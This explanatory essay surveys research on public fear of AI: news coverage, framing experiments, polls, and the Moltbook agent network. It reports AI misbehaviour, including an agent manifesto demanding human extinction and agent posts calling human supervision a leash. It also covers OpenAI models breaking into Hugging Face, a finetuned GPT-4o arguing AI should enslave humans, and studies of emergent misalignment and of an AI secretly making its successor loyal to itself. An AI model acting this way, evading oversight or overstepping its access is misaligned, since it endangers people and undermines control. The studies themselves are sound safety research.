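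The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the thirty years of newspaper coverage that Fast and Horvitz studied. This trend rests on only 231 mentions, and they counted a mention if just one of three readers noticed it. When they checked that rule on another fear, about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs they had counted did not express it. But they also found that mentions of lost control rose on Reddit between 2010 and 2015, so the trend probably wasn't limited to one newspaper.

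Some of this coverage reported warnings from experts. In 2009 the newspaper described a group of computer scientists, co-chaired by Horvitz, who were alarmed by progress in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead people to lose control of it. An article from 2015 explained the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. A newspaper may therefore mention a fear more often because experts are talking about it, regardless of what its readers feel.

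### Coverage since ChatGPT

News coverage of AI increased and mentioned danger more often after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before the release and the six months after. The number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842. The share with at least one expression of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warning language became about three times as common.

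Two people also classified 400 danger-related sentences by hand, half from before the release and half from after it. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses such as fraud, but references to broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled. Under appraisal theory, a vague threat should be more frightening because readers don't know what to prepare for.

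Human extinction remained a minor subject in news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries that mentioned some harm from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7 per cent mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, while 51 per cent mentioned harms to society such as lost jobs and political deception. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the articles, and its classifications often differed from those of human coders. In Sweden, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), most articles made no central argument about risk, and articles about short-term risks increased more than articles about long-term ones.

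Readers' impressions also depend on which outlets they follow. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers report that right-leaning American outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control when they covered the failures and dangers of AI systems. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about unreliable systems, reporting, for example, that ChatGPT's safeguards were easy to break.

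North American news about AI is more negative than AI news from some other regions, but less negative than North American news about other subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from twelve news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American articles were the most likely to draw a cautionary moral. About 33 per cent of them were negative in tone, compared with 13 to 15 per cent elsewhere. Among articles from the same North American outlets that were mainly about something else, 41 per cent were negative.

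When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because a warning about AI can itself make an article sound negative. The comparison with other subjects avoids this problem.

Some researchers think journalists have been too kind to the industry. Nearly 60 per cent of British news articles about AI from 2018 were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper between 2020 and 2023. All three compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change and presented its arrival as inevitable. João Magalhães, one of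 the researchers, says this served the interests of big technology companies. Such coverage could also make readers more afraid.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards, a Nature editorial told people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the editorial, recounts that it called stories about existential risk "fearmongering". A House of Lords committee likewise said that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

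Even before ChatGPT, some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from more pressing problems. If they were right, people who read about human extinction should become less concerned about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

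One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in wording or political slant would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating.

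| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a ten-point version of the same question, the June increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. This correction is needed because researchers who run many tests will get a few striking results by luck. In the table, only the two increases for existential harm and the February increase for immediate harm remained significant after it.

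Only one number in the last three rows is negative, whereas most should be if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. That number narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Participants also still thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

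This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one danger makes individual readers worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliament has limited time and a research funder has limited money, while someone filling in a questionnaire can rate every danger highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and treats the effects on regulation and funding as an open question. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

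Critics who think institutions are distracted would still have to show that the warnings caused the distraction. Some argue that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made people worry about extinction.

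### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave an audience at Harvard a much longer warning than the five headlines. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the book for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, and took questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, including the possible benefits of training AI on human writing.

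Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of the roughly 180 people at the event completed matching surveys before and after it. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Each chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. The average, calculated from the midpoints of these ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

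| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved the most, perhaps because many of the arguments were new to them, or because they found it harder to spot weak points. The experts had presumably heard the arguments before, so they had less reason to change their minds in either direction, and only two did. The group of newcomers was small, and the 60 per cent who moved upwards were nine people.

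The event had no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people answer differently when asked the same question twice, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce 29 rises and only six falls. Respondents might have wanted to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey, or been influenced by spending an hour among like-minded people. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the 89 respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

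These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a similar question, without the condition about unimpeded companies, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study of its success, so he had an interest in the result. A fairer test would assign people at random to hear Soares, a well-informed opponent, or a talk on something else, and ask them again a month later.

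### Extinction or jobs?

A warning can persuade people without getting them to do anything. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have this problem and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They work for the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI. They want the public to demand policies that reduce AI's risks, including the risk of extinction.

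Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why talk of extinction might fail. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides of people who had confided in chatbots.

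To test their advice, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, while those about existential risk came last.

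This method forces people to choose, so it gives a clear ranking, but it doesn't show whether even the winning message would get anyone to sign a petition or call a politician. With only three messages per theme, one clumsily worded message can lower the whole theme's ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues say this happened to mental health because of a message about an AI therapist. They state in their abstract that existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, but they also report that it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

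In the Zurich experiments, headlines about extinction made people take the danger slightly more seriously, which fits poorly with the claim that people reject reminders of death. The ranking itself is easier to accept, because someone can believe that AI might end the world and still be more likely to write to a politician about their daughter's job.

A campaign about jobs may produce only laws about jobs, such as retraining schemes and unemployment benefits, which would do nothing to stop a superintelligence from killing people. Trippenbach and colleagues expect public pressure over everyday concerns to create demand for broader measures. That is possible, but their message test can't show it.

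*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the research firm Engagious' search for an argument for AI safety rules that would appeal to both conservatives and liberals. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

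For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. A real event may persuade people who distrust the experts or wonder why executives keep building something they call dangerous.

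The August script differed in other ways too, such as openly acknowledging that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research, so its results are best treated as a promising idea to test in a proper experiment. In July, participants supported the six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, which complicates the case for frightening people at all.

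### Do warnings frighten people more than films do?

Most of these studies measured what people believed about AI rather than how they felt. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) measured fear directly in two German experiments. In the first, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version emphasized the benefits and another the risks. When the article described the chatbot plainly, readers of the benefits version trusted AI more, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. When it also called the chatbot precise or empathetic, this difference almost disappeared. Fear did not explain the difference in trust.

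In the second experiment, 868 people read a favourable or a worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about an unrelated subject. Those who read the worrying article were more afraid, and people who were more afraid trusted the chatbot less. But this difference in fear lowered trust by only about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, and which article people read made no significant overall difference to their trust. Nobody read a neutral article, so the worrying version may have raised fear or the favourable one may have lowered it. Neither article was about superior machines or extinction.

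We don't yet know whether argued warnings affect people more than fiction does. The headlines in the Zurich experiments changed beliefs by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, while *Robot & Frank* had no clear effect on people's willingness to use a care robot. But the Zurich experiments had thousands of participants, and the film experiment had only 56, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size. The film is also about a friendly robot. Nobody has randomly assigned some people to watch *The Terminator* and others to read a warning from scientists, then compared their fear.

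There is better evidence that warnings raise fear of AI than that films do, but no good evidence that warnings raise it more. The two may also depend on each other, since a film can give people a picture of the future and a news report can give them a reason to think it might come true. People in the dial tests heard about a real incident and used science fiction to describe it, much as the students in Budapest did to describe the bad futures they imagined.

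### Is it wrong to frighten people?

The word "fearmongering" implies that the fear is unjustified. A doctor who accurately tells a smoker about the risk of lung cancer may frighten him badly, but few people would blame the doctor. Whether it is wrong to frighten people about AI depends mostly on whether the danger is real.

A warning can be worth giving even if the disaster is unlikely. If the chance of extinction were 5 per cent, the median researcher's estimate in 2023, it probably wouldn't happen, but most people would still want to know about the risk. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can sensibly ignore it. But anyone can invent a terrible disaster and give it a small probability, so the probability needs some support. For superintelligence, it rests on contested arguments and personal judgement.

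A warning can be sound even if the disaster it predicts never happens. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would go wrong on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Many people decided that the danger had been imaginary. Some of the predictions were wild, but the programmers had also found and fixed many real faults.

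It is wrong to frighten people by hiding how uncertain the danger is or leaving out the reasons for doubt. The discussion at Harvard included objections, so it was better in this respect than a one-sided speech would have been. It is also unhelpful to tell people only that they are doomed, because they have a reason to act on their fear only if they think something could help, such as government restrictions on AI.

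Campaigners who choose their messages by testing them face a temptation to use false or exaggerated ones, because these may be very compelling to the people tested. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about harms to children partly because people can easily imagine a single tragic case, but they acknowledge that people then tend to overestimate how common such cases are.

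## When real chatbots and agents disparage people

Real AI systems have also produced speeches like the robot Cutie's. The most famous appeared on Moltbook, a social network that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post there, while people watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a user's computer and accounts so it can send emails, check flights and do other chores.

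### The manifesto

Within days an agent called "Evil" posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which demanded the extinction of humanity. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* (2026) quotes its claim that "Humans are a failure. Humans are made of rot and greed". The manifesto's four articles had titles such as "The Human Plague" and "The World of Steel". By 31 January an X user was sharing it as one of Moltbook's top posts. The technology investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot and called it "terrifying", according to Futurism.

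That same day, Elon Musk wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity". He was responding to a post about Moltbook by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Musk's remark was therefore about the network in general, though many people will have seen it alongside the manifesto. Karpathy doubted that the agents were forming a coordinated Skynet and worried more about computer security. The headline of Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* said that the social network threatened a "total purge" of humanity, attributing one agent's post to the whole site. The article itself was much more sceptical.

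The manifesto's charges are mostly moral. "Evil" accuses people of greed and calls them a plague, much as Agent Smith calls them a disease. "Rot" sounds like a charge of physical weakness, especially beside a promised world of steel, but it could also mean corruption. The quoted lines contain no clear charge of mental weakness, since "failure" doesn't specify what people have failed at. Unlike Cutie, "Evil" offers no argument for its conclusion and goes straight from human faults to human extinction. Another agent replied that the manifesto had "edgy teenage energy" and pointed out that humans had created the agents.

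The post received tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion. The votes are poor evidence that many agents agreed with it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed to have, and that nothing limited how fast one person's agents could post. Some of the hostility was spam. Li found 118 identical posts that offered to trade upvotes under the slogan "AI Agents United - No more humans".

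### Testing who was behind the posts

A person can influence an agent's posts by telling it what to write or by giving it a personality in advance. On Moltbook, a security hole also let people post as somebody else's agent. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz obtained credentials that would have let him impersonate any agent on the site, according to Fortune (2026).

Li, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to detect human influence from the timing of posts. Agents on OpenClaw normally wake at regular intervals of four hours or more, check the site and decide whether to post, but a person can make an agent post at any moment. Li therefore took regular gaps between posts as a sign that an agent was following its schedule, and irregular gaps as a sign that a person kept intervening.

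The measure of irregularity is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Suppose an agent posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient is about 0.18. Another agent posts four times in quick succession and once much later, with gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 15.7 hours. The average is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 6.8, so the coefficient is about 1.7. Li classified agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed.

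The data cover 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents from Moltbook's first two weeks. Li classified only the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. Of these, 15.3 per cent were autonomous, 54.8 per cent human-influenced and 29.9 per cent mixed. The unclassified agents, 82 per cent of the total, may have behaved differently.

Li also looked for the first author to write about each of six viral subjects and compared how common each subject was before and after an outage caused by the security hole. When the site returned on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents.

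| Viral subject | Timing of the first author's posts | Fall in the subject's share after the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Promotion of cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| Posts about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

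None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li attributes the first four to people and the posts about "my human" to the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Li leaves the origin of the secret languages undecided. Hostile posts were rare even at their peak, and they fell from 0.43 per cent of posts to 0.06 per cent. Li takes this fall as strong evidence that they had depended on human effort.

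That inference is weak. All six subjects became less common, and a joke about exterminating humanity may have grown stale. Li attributes the decline of "my human" to a disruption of the site's automated suggestions, so a fall after the outage doesn't always mean that people had been writing the posts. The main check on the timing method also has a problem. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular timing. Li says this was because people had to reconnect them, but elsewhere says scheduled agents needed no reconnecting and came back before their owners did.

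Irregular timing can also arise without human interference. An agent that posts every four hours but loses its connection once for 44 hours, the length Li gives for the outage, scores about 1.5 over eleven gaps unless the calculation excludes the outage. An agent can also wake on time and decide to post nothing. One agent in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of Moltbook, answered that it posts when it has something to say, "not on a schedule".

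If an agent wakes at fixed intervals and has a chance *p* of posting each time, its coefficient settles at √(1 − *p*), which is about 0.89 when the chance is one in five. The first account to post hostile content scored 0.88, so its timing fits an agent that woke on schedule and posted at random about a fifth of the time. It also fits a person who intervened now and then.

Regular timing doesn't prove independence either. An owner can use a personality file to instruct an agent to despise people, then leave it to post on schedule for weeks. The name "Evil" suggests that somebody may have done something like this. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and concedes that it can't distinguish malicious manipulation from harmless testing or artistic performance. The earliest hostile post in the data also may not be the manifesto that went viral.

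Other evidence does suggest that people were heavily involved. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. According to Live Science, two led to people marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which activity peaked during North American and European business hours. People probably helped create much of the drama on Moltbook, but timing alone doesn't establish who or what wrote the manifesto.

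### What the agents usually wrote

The manifesto was not typical of Moltbook. Brach and colleagues used software to classify the tone of about 230,000 posts from the site's first twelve days. Two thirds were neutral, 19.5 per cent positive and 13.9 per cent negative. Anger was the strongest emotion in only 63 posts, and far more posts expressed curiosity.

Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, looked for generalizations about humans in more than a million posts up to April. They left out sentences that mentioned only "people", because agents often used that word for each other. They then used the AI model GPT-5.1 to sort the remaining candidates, and it identified 10,943 generalizations. About half were mainly descriptive, such as a remark that humans have debated consciousness for millennia.

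The other 5,248 judged people, and about 73 per cent of those judgements were negative. More than two thirds of all the judgements concerned competence, and only 9 per cent concerned morality. The agents typically complained that humans are slow, fail to notice things and can't understand what machines do. Only 81 of the 10,943 generalizations used mainly biological labels such as "wetware brains". Unlike most of these judgements, the manifesto that frightened people was mostly moral. One possible reason for the difference is that people are less likely to share screenshots of complaints about slow humans.

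The dull complaints may matter more, though. Some posts argued that people are too slow and inattentive to supervise agents, and one described human supervision as a leash and a security weakness. Two comments on it agreed that agents should make themselves less dependent on human attention. Xu and colleagues treat such posts as relevant to safety even when they are role-play, because other agents read and endorse them. They didn't show that any agent acted on the posts, and they couldn't tell how many of them were prompted by people.

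### Frightening people with an idea

News about Moltbook could frighten readers regardless of who wrote the posts. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* randomly assigned 170 Americans to read a short article about either social networks for AI agents or human-centred uses of AI. Those who read about the networks saw AI as a greater existential threat than the other group did. Most of the difference came from heavy users of AI tools, and the results for general anxiety about AI were similar.

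Heavy users may have been easier to alarm because they could more easily imagine what the agents could do, even though familiarity often makes a technology seem ordinary. But only about 85 people read each article, so any comparison between heavy and light users rests on small groups. The other article may also have reassured its readers, which would widen the gap between the two articles' readers without making anyone more worried. Because the articles covered different subjects, the experiment can't show whether contempt for humans adds to the alarm that machines cause by talking among themselves.

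### Abuse that nobody seems to have requested

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework on the difficulties of ageing. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes what it suddenly told him: "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed." It also called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and asked him to die. Reddy said the message scared him for more than a day. His sister, sitting next to him, said she hadn't felt such panic in a long time.

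The message attacks Reddy's worth without naming any fault in his body, mind or conduct. The word "human" makes it sound like a verdict on the species, but the message also says that it is meant for him alone. The phrase "not special" is close to the definition of an identity threat. This is only a guess, but the subject of the homework may have contributed, because writing about old age often discusses dependence and the burden on carers, and language models continue the themes of a conversation. Google called the response "non-sensical" and said it had taken action to prevent similar ones. Some internet users suspected that Reddy had manipulated the chatbot, which he denied.

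Researchers can produce hostile answers more reliably. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws. The training examples contained nothing about the worth of human beings. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave practically none. One question asked for its philosophical thoughts about humans and AIs, so the researchers had raised the subject, though they hadn't suggested the answer.

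*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same kind of flawed code when the examples presented it as educational, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. It seems to matter that the examples show an assistant slipping dangerous code to someone who hasn't asked for it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* by training four smaller models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. After 5,400 examples, between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to Betley's eight questions were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, the share was below 0.5 per cent. Another AI model judged the answers, and the figures include every kind of harmful or hostile answer,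 so the share that were speeches about ruling humanity is unknown.

### A villain in the training data?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, including stories about killer computers. Further training then teaches it to answer as a helpful assistant. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that later training on bad advice or flawed code makes it answer as one of the villains.

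*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, supports this account. Researchers found a pattern of activity, which they named the "toxic persona", inside a model. When they strengthened this pattern, the model became misaligned. In the pretraining text, quotations from morally questionable characters activated the pattern most strongly.

Vetter and colleagues found comparable patterns in their four models. Strengthening one such pattern in Google's Gemma 3 made 62 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, more than harmful training had done. They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated such patterns, and many were about villains, domination and abuse. Training on these documents did not reliably make models hostile, and mostly made them incoherent. When another AI model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, training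 on those made up to about 10 per cent of answers misaligned. Questions and answers based on random documents had a weaker effect.

So both the subject matter and the form contributed. One interpretation is that the model has already learned a villain character from its training text, and examples of an assistant behaving badly teach it to play that part. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) disputes this interpretation. The researchers asked models to fill in a questionnaire on moral values while playing eight toxic characters. None of the characters reproduced the answers of models trained on insecure code. The researchers think the assistant's character had collapsed without a recognizable villain replacing it.

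### From stories to machines and back

If fiction shapes how models behave, it could indirectly confirm the fears it expresses. People write stories about hostile machines, companies train models on those stories, a model produces a hostile speech, and newspapers report it. The reports then become training text for later models. Tech Brew (2026) made the first part of this argument about Moltbook, suggesting that any such site would probably produce a manifesto about destroying humanity because people love stories about robots taking over the world.

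Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a language model on writing about AI changes how it behaves. They compared four versions of a fairly small model. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other. The documents included news articles, research papers and textbook chapters as well as science fiction.

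Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of imaginary situations. In one, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action.

| What the model had read | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
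| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples improved the model's behavior much more than bad ones harmed it. The improvement also extended to situations that the added documents didn't cover, so the model had not just memorized the right answers. The extra stories of bad behavior raised the rate of harmful choices by only six percentage points, and not at all in new situations. After the models were trained further as assistants, the one that had read more about misbehaving AI did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm persisted.

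Removing discussion of AI reduced harmful choices considerably, which suggests that ordinary web text makes models more likely to choose harmful actions. But the filter removed technical and neutral writing about AI along with the frightening stories, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from fiction. The models were also far less capable than leading ones, and choosing an action from two descriptions is much easier than carrying it out.

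Developers could also add good examples late. When Tice and colleagues added them only at the very end of pretraining, the finished assistant chose the harmful action about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the examples had appeared throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell slightly, by at most four percentage points. The documents about good behavior often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The filtered text contained few such situations, which may explain why adding good examples helped more than removing discussion of AI did. However, the good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment, and nobody yet knows how well they would work in much larger models.

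There is less evidence for the later part of the loop, in which future models learn from what current models write. Brach and colleagues trained a model on posts from Moltbook, and its score on a truthfulness test fell from 37 per cent to 19 per cent. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21 per cent, so the agents' writing did little or no more damage than human chatter. Brach and colleagues still warn that Moltbook posts could spread into the training data of later models. Hostile manifestos would be a tiny part of that data, and developers can filter it or add better examples. Each step from stories to machines and back is possible, but nobody has traced a single speech through all of them.

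### Reciting a speech and having a goal

A model can repeat Agent Smith's opinion of humanity without having a goal of harming people. One would expect a model with that goal to pursue it in many situations, try another method when the first failed, and do so even when nobody had mentioned humans and machines. A speech in response to one question shows none of this behaviour. Most tests of emergent misalignment also examine what models say rather than what they do. By contrast, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face pursued a practical aim through real computer systems without issuing any manifesto.

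Still, a model's hostile talk about humans can be a sign of other problems. Training GPT-4o on flawed code led it both to talk of enslaving humans and to give malicious advice. A developer whose model suddenly starts praising machine rule should therefore check what else has changed, even if the model has no plan to take power.

Words can also do harm by themselves. Reddy pointed out that Gemini's message could have reached someone who was alone and already thinking about suicide, and whether Gemini meant it would have made no difference to that person. Hostile language can also spread between machines. Xu and colleagues found 36 posts that used labels such as "meatbags" for humans and had received comments. In 11 cases a commenter used the same kind of label, and five of those commenters were doing so for the first time. The sample is very small, and the commenters may only have been matching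 the tone of the conversation, as language models tend to do.

Matching the tone becomes more dangerous when a model can act. People who use OpenClaw as an assistant may give it access to their private messages and bank accounts. An agent that is only playing a villain could still do real harm, such as sending a cruel email or emptying an account, because that is what the character would do.

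## How many people fear superior machines, and what they fear

About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, but only about a quarter of voters think it is likely to wipe out humanity. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two per cent said they were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited.

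In the months after ChatGPT came out, the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in early August 2023. It has hardly changed since. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

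Someone who tells Pew they are concerned about AI might be thinking of a cheating student, a lost job or a war against robots. Pollsters have to ask narrower questions to find out how many people fear superior machines.

### Extinction

Poll results on extinction differ widely, even within one country and one year. Politico surveyed more than 2,000 American adults in September 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and Jain (2026) discusses their answers in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In 2026, YouGov asked Americans about technology in general.

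| Pollster | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | about two thirds |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
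| Politico | "Almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity | 17% |
| The Argument | AI is one of my two most important issues | 6% |

Someone can worry that AI could threaten human survival and still think extinction unlikely, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Quinnipiac's wording is especially easy to agree with, because many things "could potentially threaten" human survival. YouGov asked whether people worry that a technology *will* end the human race, and far fewer do.

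The word "terrified" in Landymore's headline is an exaggeration. Politico asked how likely people thought a catastrophe was, which measures perceived threat rather than fear. The Argument's figures suggest that many people who perceive the threat are fairly calm about it. A quarter of all voters considered extinction likely but did not put AI among their two most important issues. This group includes nearly everyone who considered extinction likely. Perhaps they feel powerless, or they gave an answer they don't quite believe because it had no consequences for them.

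The September figures may also reflect that month's news. A researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and the company's head, Dario Amodei, asked American AI companies to slow down together. Only 26 per cent of Politico's respondents thought such warnings from AI leaders were a marketing stunt.

YouGov has repeated one question about AI since 2023. In November of that year, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 43 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The share fell to 37 per cent by March 2025, but it was 43 per cent again in June, when YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 people.

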